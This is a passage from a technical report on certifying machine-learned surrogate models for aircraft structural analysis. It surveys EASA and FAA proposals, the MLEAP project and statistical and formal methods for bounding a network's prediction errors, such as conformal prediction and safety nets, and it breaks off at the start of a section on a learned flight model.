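The second round of verification therefore examines the deployed network. The team repeats the accuracy checks and measures running time and memory use. If the conversion caused no errors, the deployed network should give the same answers as the trained one, apart from rounding differences.

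An independent reviewer then checks that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements for completeness and representativeness. Finally, the team verifies the whole tool, including the part that rejects panels outside the domain, against the original requirements.

For the panel network, these steps could leave the certifier with the following records:

| Step | Record | Flaw it could reveal |
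|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Intended use, permitted error, domain, requirements for data quality | Engineers use the tool for a rib shape outside the domain |
| Data management | Solver version and settings for each panel, deleted panels and reasons, division into sets | The team deleted panels because the solver had trouble with them |
| Learning process management | Dated plan with error measures and selection rules | The team changed the error measure after seeing the results |
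| Training | All training runs, random settings, final parameters | Nobody can reproduce the network |
| First verification | Test results by condition, known failures, number of times the team used the test set | A good average hides large errors for thin skins |
| Implementation | Conversion steps and version of the deployed network | The network in use is not the one the team tested |
| Second verification | Comparison of the trained and deployed networks | A mistake with units |
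| Independent check | Findings and corrections | The same panel is in the training and test sets |

Most of these records are easy to make at the time but hard to reconstruct later. The hardest is the number of times the team looked at the test set, because a team that didn't keep count must rely on memory.

### What EASA has proposed and what already binds

EASA's current proposals grew out of Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, which is also the source of the objectives in the 2024 slides. EASA described these objectives as usable but not definitive guidance and did not promise that meeting them would lead to approval. But EASA can refer to the paper in a certification review item, a document that deals with a particular issue in one applicant's project, so the non-binding objectives can become part of negotiations with that applicant.

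EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is the first step towards rules. It responds to the AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the techniques covered are supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. Training a network on labelled solver runs is supervised learning.

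EASA's September paper lists what the agency expects under AI assurance:

- defined requirements, with verification and validation
- robustness testing, monitoring of performance and control of versions
- controls on how the applicant collects, selects and labels data, and on their quality and representativeness
- a clear link to the aviation safety assessment

For an engineering tool, the last item would require an applicant to show what happens to the aircraft if the network overestimates a panel's strength, and which later test or calculation could catch the mistake.

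EASA's consultation list shows that the NPA was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the agency planned a second NPA for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations of individual aviation domains. The second NPA was not on EASA's consultation list in late July, and Ryan still described it as a future step in September.

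Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning and other techniques to the framework. EASA announced it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called the document a proposed issue in its September conference paper. The additions change little for a panel network trained once on labelled examples, but they would matter more for an optimiser that learns by trial and error which panel layout to propose.

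| Text | Status | Relevance to an engineering tool on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's design rules for type certificates | Binding | Apply to any calculation in a compliance report, learned or not |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Published, not binding | EASA may use its objectives in a particular project |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds techniques such as reinforcement learning |
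| NPA 2025-07 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | General framework, not yet linked to the rules for aircraft design |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026; not out by September | Could make that link |
| EASA's filter for AI tools | Position in a conference paper | Addresses tools directly, but without detailed objectives |

EASA's detailed specifications are normally not binding by themselves, even after adoption, so an applicant may usually propose an equivalent method.

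### How far the framework reaches tools on the ground

EASA's learning assurance extends beyond onboard equipment. Issue 2 includes examples of AI that detects damage in images from ultrasonic and X-ray inspections, helps plan corrosion inspections, and estimates engine thrust and emissions. Estimating thrust is fairly close to what an engineering tool does, since a model predicts a physical quantity from other data.

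EASA treats tools as a separate task, however. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, divide the agency's work for 2024 to 2027 into the extended concept paper, the rulemaking on trustworthiness, and "trustworthy AI tools". The NPA is therefore probably not EASA's final position on tools, and an applicant should be careful about presenting it as a ready-made standard for them.

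The roadmap's levels of AI, which describe how the AI and its human user share the work, also fit engineering tools poorly. A network that predicts a panel's strength for an engineer resembles Level 1, in which AI assists people. A network that decides which load cases to simulate is closer to Level 2, in which AI makes decisions under human oversight. But if the strength prediction goes straight into the compliance report, while engineers simulate many extra load cases, the safety argument depends more on the Level 1 network. EASA's filter, which is based on whether anyone independently verifies the output, is a better guide to how much evidence the tool needs.

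Most of the data and training steps apply to a ground tool with little change. The limits on time and memory matter less, because an engineer can wait a few seconds for an answer. Human factors are still relevant, since an engineer who has seen 1,000 good predictions may stop questioning the next one.

AI tools for certification work are also emerging. Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September. Conference attendees voted on the winners, so a medal would not show whether EASA accepts the tool's output.

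### The FAA's issue papers and the joint standard

The FAA has taken a more gradual approach than EASA. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it planned to start with lower-risk uses and refine its methods with experience. When a project raises a question that existing rules and guidance don't settle, the FAA can open an issue paper, which records the problem, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they agree on.

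An issue paper deals with an actual product, so the FAA doesn't have to guess which evidence will matter. For the panel network, the FAA might ask only for more physical tests of thin skins and a limit on rib height. But issue papers often contain confidential data, so the next applicant may never learn what the FAA accepted. Two companies with similar tools could also receive different demands.

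A company can learn from EASA's published objectives what to record before it trains a network. This helps because replacing an unsuitable data set may require thousands of new solver runs or another series of tests. However, EASA wrote many of the objectives before anyone had much experience of certifying learned systems, and some may turn out to be unnecessary or too weak.

In practice the two authorities are closer than this suggests. EASA's certification review items serve much the same purpose as issue papers, and both authorities are waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard planned for the end of 2026. EASA has said since Issue 2 that it would use the joint working group's progress to complete its means of compliance.

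Even after publication, the new standard would become an accepted means of compliance only once the authorities recognised it in their own guidance, as they did with DO-178C. It covers aeronautical products that contain AI, so an applicant who wants to use it for a design-office tool would have to agree with the authority on which parts apply. Until the authorities recognise the standard, a company that needs approval on both sides of the Atlantic could keep the records of the W-shaped process and use them to answer both an issue paper and a review item.

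### What the MLEAP project tried

EASA's objectives require an applicant to show that data are complete and representative, but don't specify how to show it. The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for practical methods from May 2022 to May 2024, with €1.475 million from the European Union. Its members were Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a company that analyses the robustness of AI. EASA used early findings in Issue 2 and planned to use the final report in its rulemaking and in work on the joint standard, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

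One of the project's three aviation cases was a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. It had to handle French and Chinese accents. The four public collections in the project's slides add up to about 34 hours of speech. About 60 per cent of this comes from a single collection with Czech accents, and none of the four is listed as including Chinese accents. Only Airbus's own 150 hours of recordings included them. A developer with access only to the public data could have collected ten times as much of the same kind, and it still would not have been representative of the accents the system had to handle.

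Another system looked for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. Such a target can mislead if damage is rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show damage, a program that always reports "no damage" is 99 per cent accurate even though it finds none of the damage. The team therefore also needs a target for the share of damage found. The project listed finding suitable measures among the main challenges of this case.

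ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, was the case most like an engineering surrogate. Its original version looks up each manoeuvre in large tables, and the project studied neural networks that replace the tables. The developers split the domain among 45 networks. A developer can check the networks against every table entry, which is about as complete as a test can be. A surrogate for panel strength can't be tested this way, because a panel's dimensions vary continuously and nobody has a table with the right strength for each panel.

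To study data quality, the MLEAP consortium reviewed more than 80 sources and identified over 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It tried methods on simple data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation cases. Several gave useful information about tables and images, but those tried on speech did not help. No method could measure completeness or representativeness directly or separate the factors, so experts had to interpret all the results.

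The consortium recommends that developers use the operational design domain to decide what data they need before collecting any, then improve the data wherever the trained model performs badly. For the panel network, large errors on tall ribs would be a reason to run the solver on more tall ribs. The team should find those errors with the validation set, because if they used the test set, it would no longer be an independent check.

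The consortium compared mathematical bounds on how much worse a model may do on new data. It found that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters give better figures to networks that generalise worse. An applicant therefore has to justify its choice of bound and cannot just quote the most favourable one. The consortium also lists common development mistakes, such as unsuitable error measures and badly divided data sets.

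The work on robustness covered three approaches. Developers can disturb the inputs and observe the result, estimate statistically how often a disturbance causes a problem, or use formal methods to prove that the output stays within limits. In the panel network, a test might try 100 skin thicknesses between 1.98 and 2.02 mm, while a proof would cover every thickness in that range. Neither shows that the prediction is correct, because a network that gave 500 kN for every panel would pass both.

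The consortium says its work is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and its views do not commit EASA. It found no single method that would satisfy the data objectives, and none of its three aviation cases involved predicting strength, airflow or fatigue life. An applicant with a panel network can borrow the methods for tabular data but still has to agree with EASA on what is enough to meet the objectives.

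### A good process can still produce a wrong model

A company could follow every step of the W-shaped process, keep all the records and still end up with a network that overstates strength. Complete records show that the developers worked carefully, but they do not show that the network is right. Conventional software standards have a similar weakness, as Holloway and Graydon's difficulty in tracing the reasoning behind DO-178C suggests. But a reviewer of conventional software can at least trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, whereas nobody can trace the 5 per cent limit on overstated strength to particular parameters of a network.

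Defenders of the process can reply that it includes direct tests of the model. EASA's objectives call for measured performance on the test set, coverage of the requirements and checks under adverse conditions, and a network can fail all of these even if its documentation is good. Defenders can also point out that a test result means little without a record of how it was produced.

Suppose a company's 50,000 panels consist of 500 basic designs with 100 variations each. If it assigns panels to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test panel shares a basic design with panels in the training set, and the network's average error might be 1 per cent. If the company instead keeps all the variations of 50 designs out of training, the error on those might be 6 per cent. The second figure is the relevant one for a new design. A certifier who sees only "1 per cent error on 5,000 unseen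 panels" needs the record of how the company divided the data to tell which test it ran.

That reply is a convincing defence of keeping records, but it doesn't show that records are enough. The record in this example helps only if somebody reads it and knows why related panels are a problem. An auditor who only checks that the company documented how it split the data would pass both versions. The process also can't correct a permitted error that was set too high from the start, or reveal that the solver mislabelled thousands of panels.

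Engineering tools have an advantage over on-board AI here. A landing system has to work in conditions that nobody can check beforehand, but a design team can run the solver on the panels it has chosen and break a few of them in a test rig before the aircraft flies. These checks give the applicant evidence about the actual design that training records can't. The certifier still has to ask how large the network's error could be on panels that nobody simulates or tests.

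## How to bound the error of a learned model

A certifier who must rely on a network's prediction for a panel that nobody will simulate or test needs to know how wrong the prediction could be and how sure the applicant is of that limit. A useful answer would be that, within its domain of use, the network overstates strength by more than 5 per cent on at most 1 panel in 100, with 95 per cent confidence. Applicants are more likely to have an average test error, which is not enough to derive such a statement.

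### Equal averages, unequal risk

An error is optimistic if it makes the structure look safer than it is, and conservative if it makes it look less safe. Overstating a panel's strength or fatigue life is optimistic, but overstating the load on it is conservative. A conservative error usually adds weight or expense, while an optimistic one can result in an aircraft with a weak panel.

Suppose three networks each have an average absolute error of 2 per cent on 100 test panels. Each predicts that a new panel can carry 108 per cent of the required load.

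| Network | Errors on the test panels | True strength of the new panel if it has the worst overstatement in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Overstates 50 panels by 2%, understates 50 by 2% | 105.9% |
| B | Off by 1% either way on 95 panels, overstates 5 by 21% | 89.3% |
| C | Off by 1% either way on 95 panels, understates 5 by 21% | 106.9% |

Only network B could let a weak panel through, and you can't tell that from the average error. The largest error in a test is more informative, but new panels can produce larger ones. If the next panel resembles the 100 test panels, it has a 1 in 101 chance of producing a larger error than any of them. Over 10,000 new panels, the company should expect about 99 such errors.

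### The aircraft-stress study

In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2025) say the aircraft industry has no clear definition of a certifiable validation procedure for surrogate models. They propose a ten-step procedure, in which the developer goes back to improve the model at some steps. They illustrate it with a network that predicts whether parts of an aircraft structure will fail during various flight manoeuvres.

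The 2024 preprint of *Towards certification* describes a network that predicts six reserve factors, one for each type of failure, from 26 inputs describing the structure's internal loads and geometry. A reserve factor is the load a part can carry divided by the load it must carry, so the panel at 108 per cent has a reserve factor of 1.08. The lowest of the six determines whether the part is strong enough. If the network overestimates that one, a part that is too weak could pass, even if the other five predictions are accurate.

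A statement of uncertainty is also weaker when it has to cover six outputs. If the reserve factor for each type of failure has a 95 per cent chance of lying within its stated range, the chance that all six do could be as low as 70 per cent. An applicant who wants 95 per cent for the whole part needs each range to hold about 99.2 per cent of the time.

Before relying on a test score, the procedure checks how the developer split the data into training and test sets. It looks for test points that are too close to training points, which make the network look better than it is, and for isolated test points, where the network had little nearby training data to learn from.

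The network achieved an *R*² of 0.999 and still made some extreme errors. *R*² measures how much of the variation in the true values a model reproduces:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean).

Suppose 10,000 reserve factors have a standard deviation of 1, so the denominator of *R*², the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, is 10,000. If the network predicts 9,990 of them perfectly and overstates the other 10 by 1.0 each, the sum of squared errors is 10 and *R*² is 0.999. One of those 10 parts could have a true reserve factor of 0.5 and a predicted one of 1.5.

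Lacasa and colleagues examine the sign of each error and where the errors concentrate. Regions with few samples are an obvious place to look. The procedure then adds a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability.

When several intervals are available for the same prediction, the conservative choice is to keep the full range they cover. *Towards certification* keeps only the range they share and calls this the most conservative choice, but the shared range is narrower than any of the original intervals. Suppose one interval for a reserve factor runs from 0.97 to 1.09 and another from 1.02 to 1.14. The shared range, 1.02 to 1.09, suggests that the part is safe, although the first interval includes failure. The full range, 0.97 to 1.14, still includes it. If each interval is right 95 per cent of the time, the shared range may be right only 90 per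 cent of the time.

The procedure also defines an applicability domain, the region in which engineers may use the network. No evidence supports the stated interval for a part outside that region, even if the interval is narrow.

### The fatigue-life study with Airbus Defence and Space

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez et al., 2025) applies several of these checks to metal fatigue. The team included engineers from Airbus Defence and Space, and the data came from 38 places in the wing of a tactical aircraft. Fatigue life here means the number of flights before a detectable crack starts.

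Engineers normally simulate the airflow and the structure for each part of a flight, work out how often the stress rises and falls, and calculate the damage from the material's known behaviour. A single network learned this whole chain poorly, so the team divided it into stages:

1. A network predicts the stresses at each location from flight data such as airspeed, altitude and mass. Simple quadratic formulas do this for taxiing.
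2. Two more networks predict the damage. One covers the large swing in stress between ground and flight, and the other covers gusts and manoeuvres.
3. A conventional formula, Miner's rule, adds up the damage and gives the fatigue life.

If *n* flights cause damage *D*<sub>ground–air</sub> and *D*<sub>gusts</sub>, and a crack starts when the total reaches 1, the life is

*N* = *n* / (*D*<sub>ground–air</sub> + *D*<sub>gusts</sub>).

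For example, if 2,000 flights cause damage of 0.015 and 0.005, the total is 0.02 and the predicted life is 2,000/0.02, or 100,000 flights. A reviewer can check each stage separately, which isn't possible with a single network.

The 38 locations, seven types of mission and four levels of stress concentration (how much a hole or notch raises the local stress) give 1,064 combinations. For each location, the team randomly assigned five missions to training, one to validation and one to testing. This is a stricter test than a random split of all the combinations, because all four stress levels for a given location and mission stay in the same set. But the training data include every test location under other missions, so the test doesn't measure the error at a new location. The team also removed extreme and unrealistic values, which left 869 combinations for one damage network and 744 for the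 other. A certifier would want to know why the team removed up to 30 per cent of the cases.

The predicted stresses in flight were accurate, with average errors between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. The errors grew in the later stages:

| Prediction | Average error | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the ground–air swing | 8.12% | 3.67% | 80.95% |
| Damage from gusts and manoeuvres | 9.49% | 4.94% | 202.29% |
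| Fatigue life, all test cases | 11.37% | 3.60% | 424.89% |
| Fatigue life between 1,000 and 1 million flights | 3.99% | 2.88% | 17.65% |

The study reports these errors without a sign, but the largest error in fatigue life must be an overestimate. A predicted life can't be negative, so it can't be more than 100 per cent too low. An error of 424.89 per cent therefore means a predicted life about 5.25 times the true one. This error probably comes from the case with the largest error in ground–air damage, because understating the damage by 80.95 per cent would make the predicted life 1/(1 − 0.8095), or about 5.25, times the true one.

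Ladrón and colleagues argue that large errors above 1 million flights don't matter, because no aircraft will fly that often. This is reasonable if the true life is that long. In use, however, an engineer sees only the predicted life, so the applicant also has to show that the network won't predict more than 1 million flights for a part with a short life. No such case appeared in the test, but the test was small.

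For lives between 1,000 and 1 million flights, the team used the validation set to estimate that 95 per cent of errors stay below 13.5 per cent. On the test set, 80 of 84 predictions (95.24 per cent) met this limit, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 88.25 to 98.69 per cent.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The team had already used the validation set to tune the networks, so their errors on it may be smaller than on new data. The 84 predictions also come from at most 38 pairs of location and mission, and errors are likely to be similar across the four versions of a pair. The confidence interval treats every prediction as independent, so it is probably too narrow. The limit also covers errors in both directions, although only overestimates of life are dangerous. Ladrón and colleagues mention penalising optimistic predictions during training as future work.

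The study takes its "true" lives from the conventional calculation, not from fatigue tests, so the 13.5 per cent covers the surrogate's error but not the calculation's own. Although its title includes the word "certifiable", the study reports no acceptance by an authority. It presents the networks as a fast complement to the usual simulations.

The study also found somewhat larger errors near the edge of the data. One of the seven missions differed from the others in altitude and mass. Its average error for stress in steady flight was 1.12 per cent, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 per cent for the rest. The average error in fatigue life was 10.21 per cent for eight isolated test points and 0.76 per cent for three points very close to the training data. The team would need new data for a fuselage or another aircraft.

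### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's predictions without assuming that its errors follow a particular distribution. It needs a calibration set, which is data that the developer did not use to train or choose the model. Calibration here means setting the width of the interval, without changing the model's parameters.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain the method in detail. For the panel network, the simplest version works as follows:

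1. Take *n* calibration panels with known strengths *y*<sub>i</sub> and have the network predict each one.
2. Calculate the absolute errors *s*<sub>i</sub> = |*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>|, where *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the prediction, and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the desired coverage *C*, the share of new panels whose true strength should lie inside the interval.
4. Calculate *m* = ⌈(*n* + 1) × *C*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let *Q* be the *m*-th smallest error.
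5. For each new panel, report the interval from *ŷ* − *Q* to *ŷ* + *Q*.

If the new panel comes from the same source as the calibration panels, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 errors. The chance that its error is no larger than *Q* is therefore at least *m*/(*n* + 1), which is at least *C*.

With 50 calibration panels and a coverage of 95 per cent, *m* is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49. If the 49th smallest error is 22 kN and the network predicts 540 kN for a new panel, the interval runs from 518 to 562 kN. If that panel must carry 520 kN, it would not qualify, because the lower end of the interval is below that load.

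The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The company has only one. If it happens to pick 50 panels that the network finds easy, *Q* will be too small and every later interval too narrow. Coverage falls below a given value *c* when at least 49 of the 50 calibration errors are smaller than the error that a share *c* of all panels stay below. The probability of this is

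P(coverage < *c*) = *c*<sup>50</sup> + 50*c*<sup>49</sup>(1 − *c*).

For *c* = 0.95, 28 per cent of companies that follow the method correctly would get less than the stated coverage. One in 20 would get less than about 90.9 per cent, and one in 100 less than about 87.5 per cent. At 90.9 per cent, about 910 of 10,000 new panels would lie outside their intervals, instead of the 500 the certifier expected. A larger calibration set reduces the problem only gradually. With 100 points and a stated coverage of 90 per cent, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that about 46 per cent of intervals fell short, and about 10 per cent had coverage below 86 per cent.

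The developer can set a minimum coverage and how confident it must be that the interval calculated from its own tests achieves it. It then moves up the sorted list of errors until the probability of falling short is low enough. With 50 panels, even the largest error isn't enough for 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, because there is a 7.7 per cent probability (0.95<sup>50</sup>) that all 50 errors are too small. The developer can claim at least 94.2 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, or it can test nine more panels, which lowers the probability to 4.8 per cent. With 93 panels, it could use the second-largest error, so that one unusual panel would no longer determine the width of every interval.

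The certifier is mainly concerned with overstated strength, so the applicant could use the signed error *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub> instead. If the largest overstatement among 59 calibration panels is 20 kN, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that, for at least 95 per cent of similar panels, the network overstates strength by no more than 20 kN. Using the signed error keeps understated strengths from widening this limit unnecessarily.

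Coverage can be good overall but poor in one region. If panels with tall, thin ribs make up 4 per cent of the total, all of them could lie outside their intervals while overall coverage stays above 95 per cent. A developer can calculate a separate interval for each region, but each region then needs its own calibration data. Twenty regions with 59 panels each would require 1,180 panels.

The guarantee also fails when the new panels don't come from the same source as the calibration panels, as with a new alloy. This can happen inside the domain too, when an optimiser picks the panel with the highest predicted strength, because the network has often overestimated that panel. The engineer can't tell this from the width of the interval, since *Q* is the same for every panel.

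### What a run of clean trials proves

Coverage of 95 per cent leaves one panel in 20 outside the limit, and an airframe has far more than 20 panels. An applicant may therefore want to show that errors beyond some limit are very rare. The simplest evidence is a series of independent trials in which no such error occurs.

Define a failure as overstating a panel's strength by more than 5 per cent, and let *p* be the unknown probability of a failure. The chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

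(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000, that limit falls to 0.1 per cent. If one of 300 trials fails, the limit is about 1.6 per cent. If the developer retrains the network to correct that failure, the earlier trials no longer count, and the new network must be tested on a new set of panels.

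The trials also have to be independent. If 300 test panels are ten variations on each of 30 designs, and the network tends to get all ten variations of a design right or all ten wrong, the panels provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. The limit on the error rate is then about 10 per cent.

The usual target for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Certifiers don't apply this target directly to a strength calculation, but it shows how little testing alone can prove. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion would require about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial takes a ten-minute solver run, 100 computers would need about 570 years. These runs would only compare the network with the solver, and comparing it with physical tests would require breaking 3 billion panels, which is impossible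 in practice.

Testing can't show that conventional flight software meets such figures either. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation's software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a careful development process. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects authorities to demand both failure probabilities and a careful development process for learned components.

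One method starts from the safety assessment and works out how often the model may be wrong. For example, a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. The system takes 12 pictures of each sign and gives a warning if the model recognises the sign in at least 6. If the errors are independent, the model may miss the sign in up to 12.4 per cent of the pictures, a rate the developer can test. The weakness is the assumption of independence, because mud on the sign could spoil all 12 pictures.

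An applicant with an engineering tool could reason the same way. If the network misses 1 weak panel in 100 and a later check catches 9 in 10 of those, only 1 weak panel in 1,000 gets past both. But if the later check uses a solver with the same blind spot as the network's training data, it may catch none of them.

If a model makes no errors in trials, that result bounds its failure rate only for the mix of panels tested. For example, three thousand correct predictions for aluminium panels do not bound the failure rate for composite ones.

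### Proofs about a network

Some bounds don't require a clean record. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result in statistics, limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. To be within *ε* of the true rate, except with probability *δ*, a developer needs

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent samples. For his sign detector, Pai chose a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and a probability of 0.1 per cent, which requires 26,393 samples. Because the tolerance is squared, the inequality is even less practical for rare failures. At 95 per cent confidence, a tolerance of one in a billion would take nearly 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

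Other bounds use the size of the network and its training error. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA acknowledges in its guidance that these bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

Formal verification instead proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a range. Suppose the solver gives 500 kN for a skin thickness of 2.0 mm and 520 kN for 2.1 mm, and engineers know that strength rises with thickness between these values. The solver would then give at least 500 kN for any thickness in between. If verification proves that the network never predicts more than 524 kN in this range, the network can't overstate the solver's result by more than 24 kN, even at untested thicknesses.

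Such a proof doesn't depend on a lucky choice of test panels, but it takes a lot of computation because 20 inputs create an enormous number of ranges to cover. *Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Certification Using Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out that verifying properties of a common type of network belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects to find a generally fast method. Researchers have proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

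The 24 kN limit also depends on strength always rising with thickness. If it doesn't, the limit is wrong, although the proof about the network's output is still correct. The proof does not cover a 2.2 mm panel, so the network could return any number for one.

### A formula inside a behaviour envelope

A developer can make the mathematics easier by replacing the network with a formula. In symbolic regression, a computer searches combinations of elementary functions, such as powers, roots and logarithms, for a short formula that fits the data. *Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Certification Using Symbolic Regression*, from the University of Stuttgart, combines this with a "behaviour envelope", a description by experts of how the physical system can and can't behave.

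The envelope may include minimum and maximum values, the number of turning points, whether the output can jump, or a curve the output must not cross. For a physical quantity, the units on both sides of the formula must also match. The developer first checks the formula against test data and then proves that it stays inside the envelope between the test points. If a plate's buckling load is *c* × *t*³, where *t* is its thickness and *c* a positive constant, the slope is 3*ct*². This is positive for every thickness, so one line of algebra proves that the predicted load never falls as the plate gets thicker. A similar proof for a network with thousands of parameters could take a lot of computing.

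The method suits problems with a few inputs and well-understood physics. A short formula may be hard to find for a panel with 20 inputs and several types of failure. A formula can also stay inside the envelope and still be wrong. If the envelope allows strengths between 450 and 550 kN for a panel that fails at 500 kN, a formula proven to stay inside it could still overstate the strength by up to 10 per cent.

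The experts can also be wrong about the physics. An expert might require the predicted strength to rise with rib height, forgetting that very tall ribs buckle. A formula that correctly describes the resulting drop in strength would violate the envelope, so the developer would reject it and keep one that overestimates the strength of the weakest panels.

The proof of the error bound covers only the stated range of thicknesses, although engineers can put any thickness into the formula, including values far beyond the data. A formula with the right physical shape may extrapolate better than a network, but it can still be wrong outside that range. For example, a thick plate may yield before it buckles, and the buckling formula will then overstate its strength more and more as the thickness increases.

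### Safety nets: a network with a list of its mistakes

If a model has a finite number of possible inputs, a developer can check them all. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), did this for networks that imitate the tables in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the correct answer in a separate table, called a safety net. In operation, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, so its error does not need to be estimated.

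The networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the grid points in the system for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77 per cent in the system for vertical manoeuvres. With their safety nets, they take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare this with at least 4 GiB for a table-based version of the real system, but their own systems are simplified. Their grids have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million points, so plain lists with one byte of advice per point would take up about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets alone. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, so the networks may eventually save memory, but much less than the comparison with 4 GiB suggests.

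A design office has less to gain from this method. To build a safety net for panel strength, the company would have to run the solver at every grid point. It could then use those results directly, because memory is not scarce on an engineer's computer as it is on an aircraft. The method is more useful for a company that already has a huge table and wants to distribute it as a small file.

Between grid points, the guarantee depends on how inputs are rounded. Christensen and colleagues' system rounds to the nearest point. If a table of plate strengths has entries for 2.0 and 2.1 mm, a plate of 2.06 mm gets the value for 2.1 mm. The buckling load grows with the cube of the thickness, so this overstates the strength by about 6 per cent. Rounding down to 2.0 mm would be conservative, but for rib height, neither rounding up nor rounding down is always safe.

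Even an input the table was not built for has a nearest grid point. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Unless other software rejects a faster aircraft, the system will treat it as flying at 200 feet per second and give advice that is correct only for that speed.

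### Adding a margin

Engineers can also allow for the network's errors by deducting a margin from its predictions. Fatigue engineers already use scatter factors to allow for variation between specimens, and the FAA requires a similar deduction for some simulated seat tests. A margin is easy to explain and works with any model, but the applicant still needs evidence for its size.

Suppose the applicant has shown that the network overstates strength by at most 5 per cent relative to the solver, and that the solver overstates it by at most 6 per cent relative to real panels. If both errors are at their limits, a panel predicted to have 108 per cent of the required strength actually has 108/(1.05 × 1.06), or about 97 per cent, and is too weak. If the errors are independent, they will rarely reach their limits together. The applicant could then combine them as √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8 per cent,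 which gives an estimated strength of 100.2 per cent. Whether the panel passes therefore depends on whether the errors are independent, which is doubtful if the network and the solver are both least accurate for the same thin panels.

A large margin reduces the benefit of the tool. If the company makes every panel 10 per cent stronger to cover an error that occurs only with tall ribs, the aircraft carries unnecessary weight. The company would do better to use a small margin for ordinary panels and run the solver on those with tall ribs.

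A margin based on errors inside the domain is not reliable outside it. In the earlier table of invented panels, the surrogate overstated the solver's result by 55 kN, or about 11 per cent, for a panel unlike its training data, so an allowance of 5 per cent would have been too small. For such a panel, the tool should direct the engineer to the solver instead of giving a strength, because a number with a margin already deducted looks safer than it is.

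## An AI flight model tried against EASA's rules

MODEL-SI was a research project on whether a learned flight model could help certify an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. EASA commissioned it from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), which worked on it from December 2022 to August 2024 with a budget of €700,000. The team built a digital twin, a computer model of one aircraft that engineers keep updating with new data, and compared it with flights of the real aircraft. The conclusions are ZHAW's and do not commit EASA, although three EASA employees helped write a conference paper on the project.

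An aircraft with several rotors and computerised controls can fly in a huge number of combinations of speed, rotor settings and failures. *MODEL-SI*, EASA's summary of the project, calls it impractical to explore them all in flight. Detailed airflow simulations are too slow to cover the rest, so EASA wanted a simpler model that engineers could run many times to find the loads on the aircraft.

### The drone and the network

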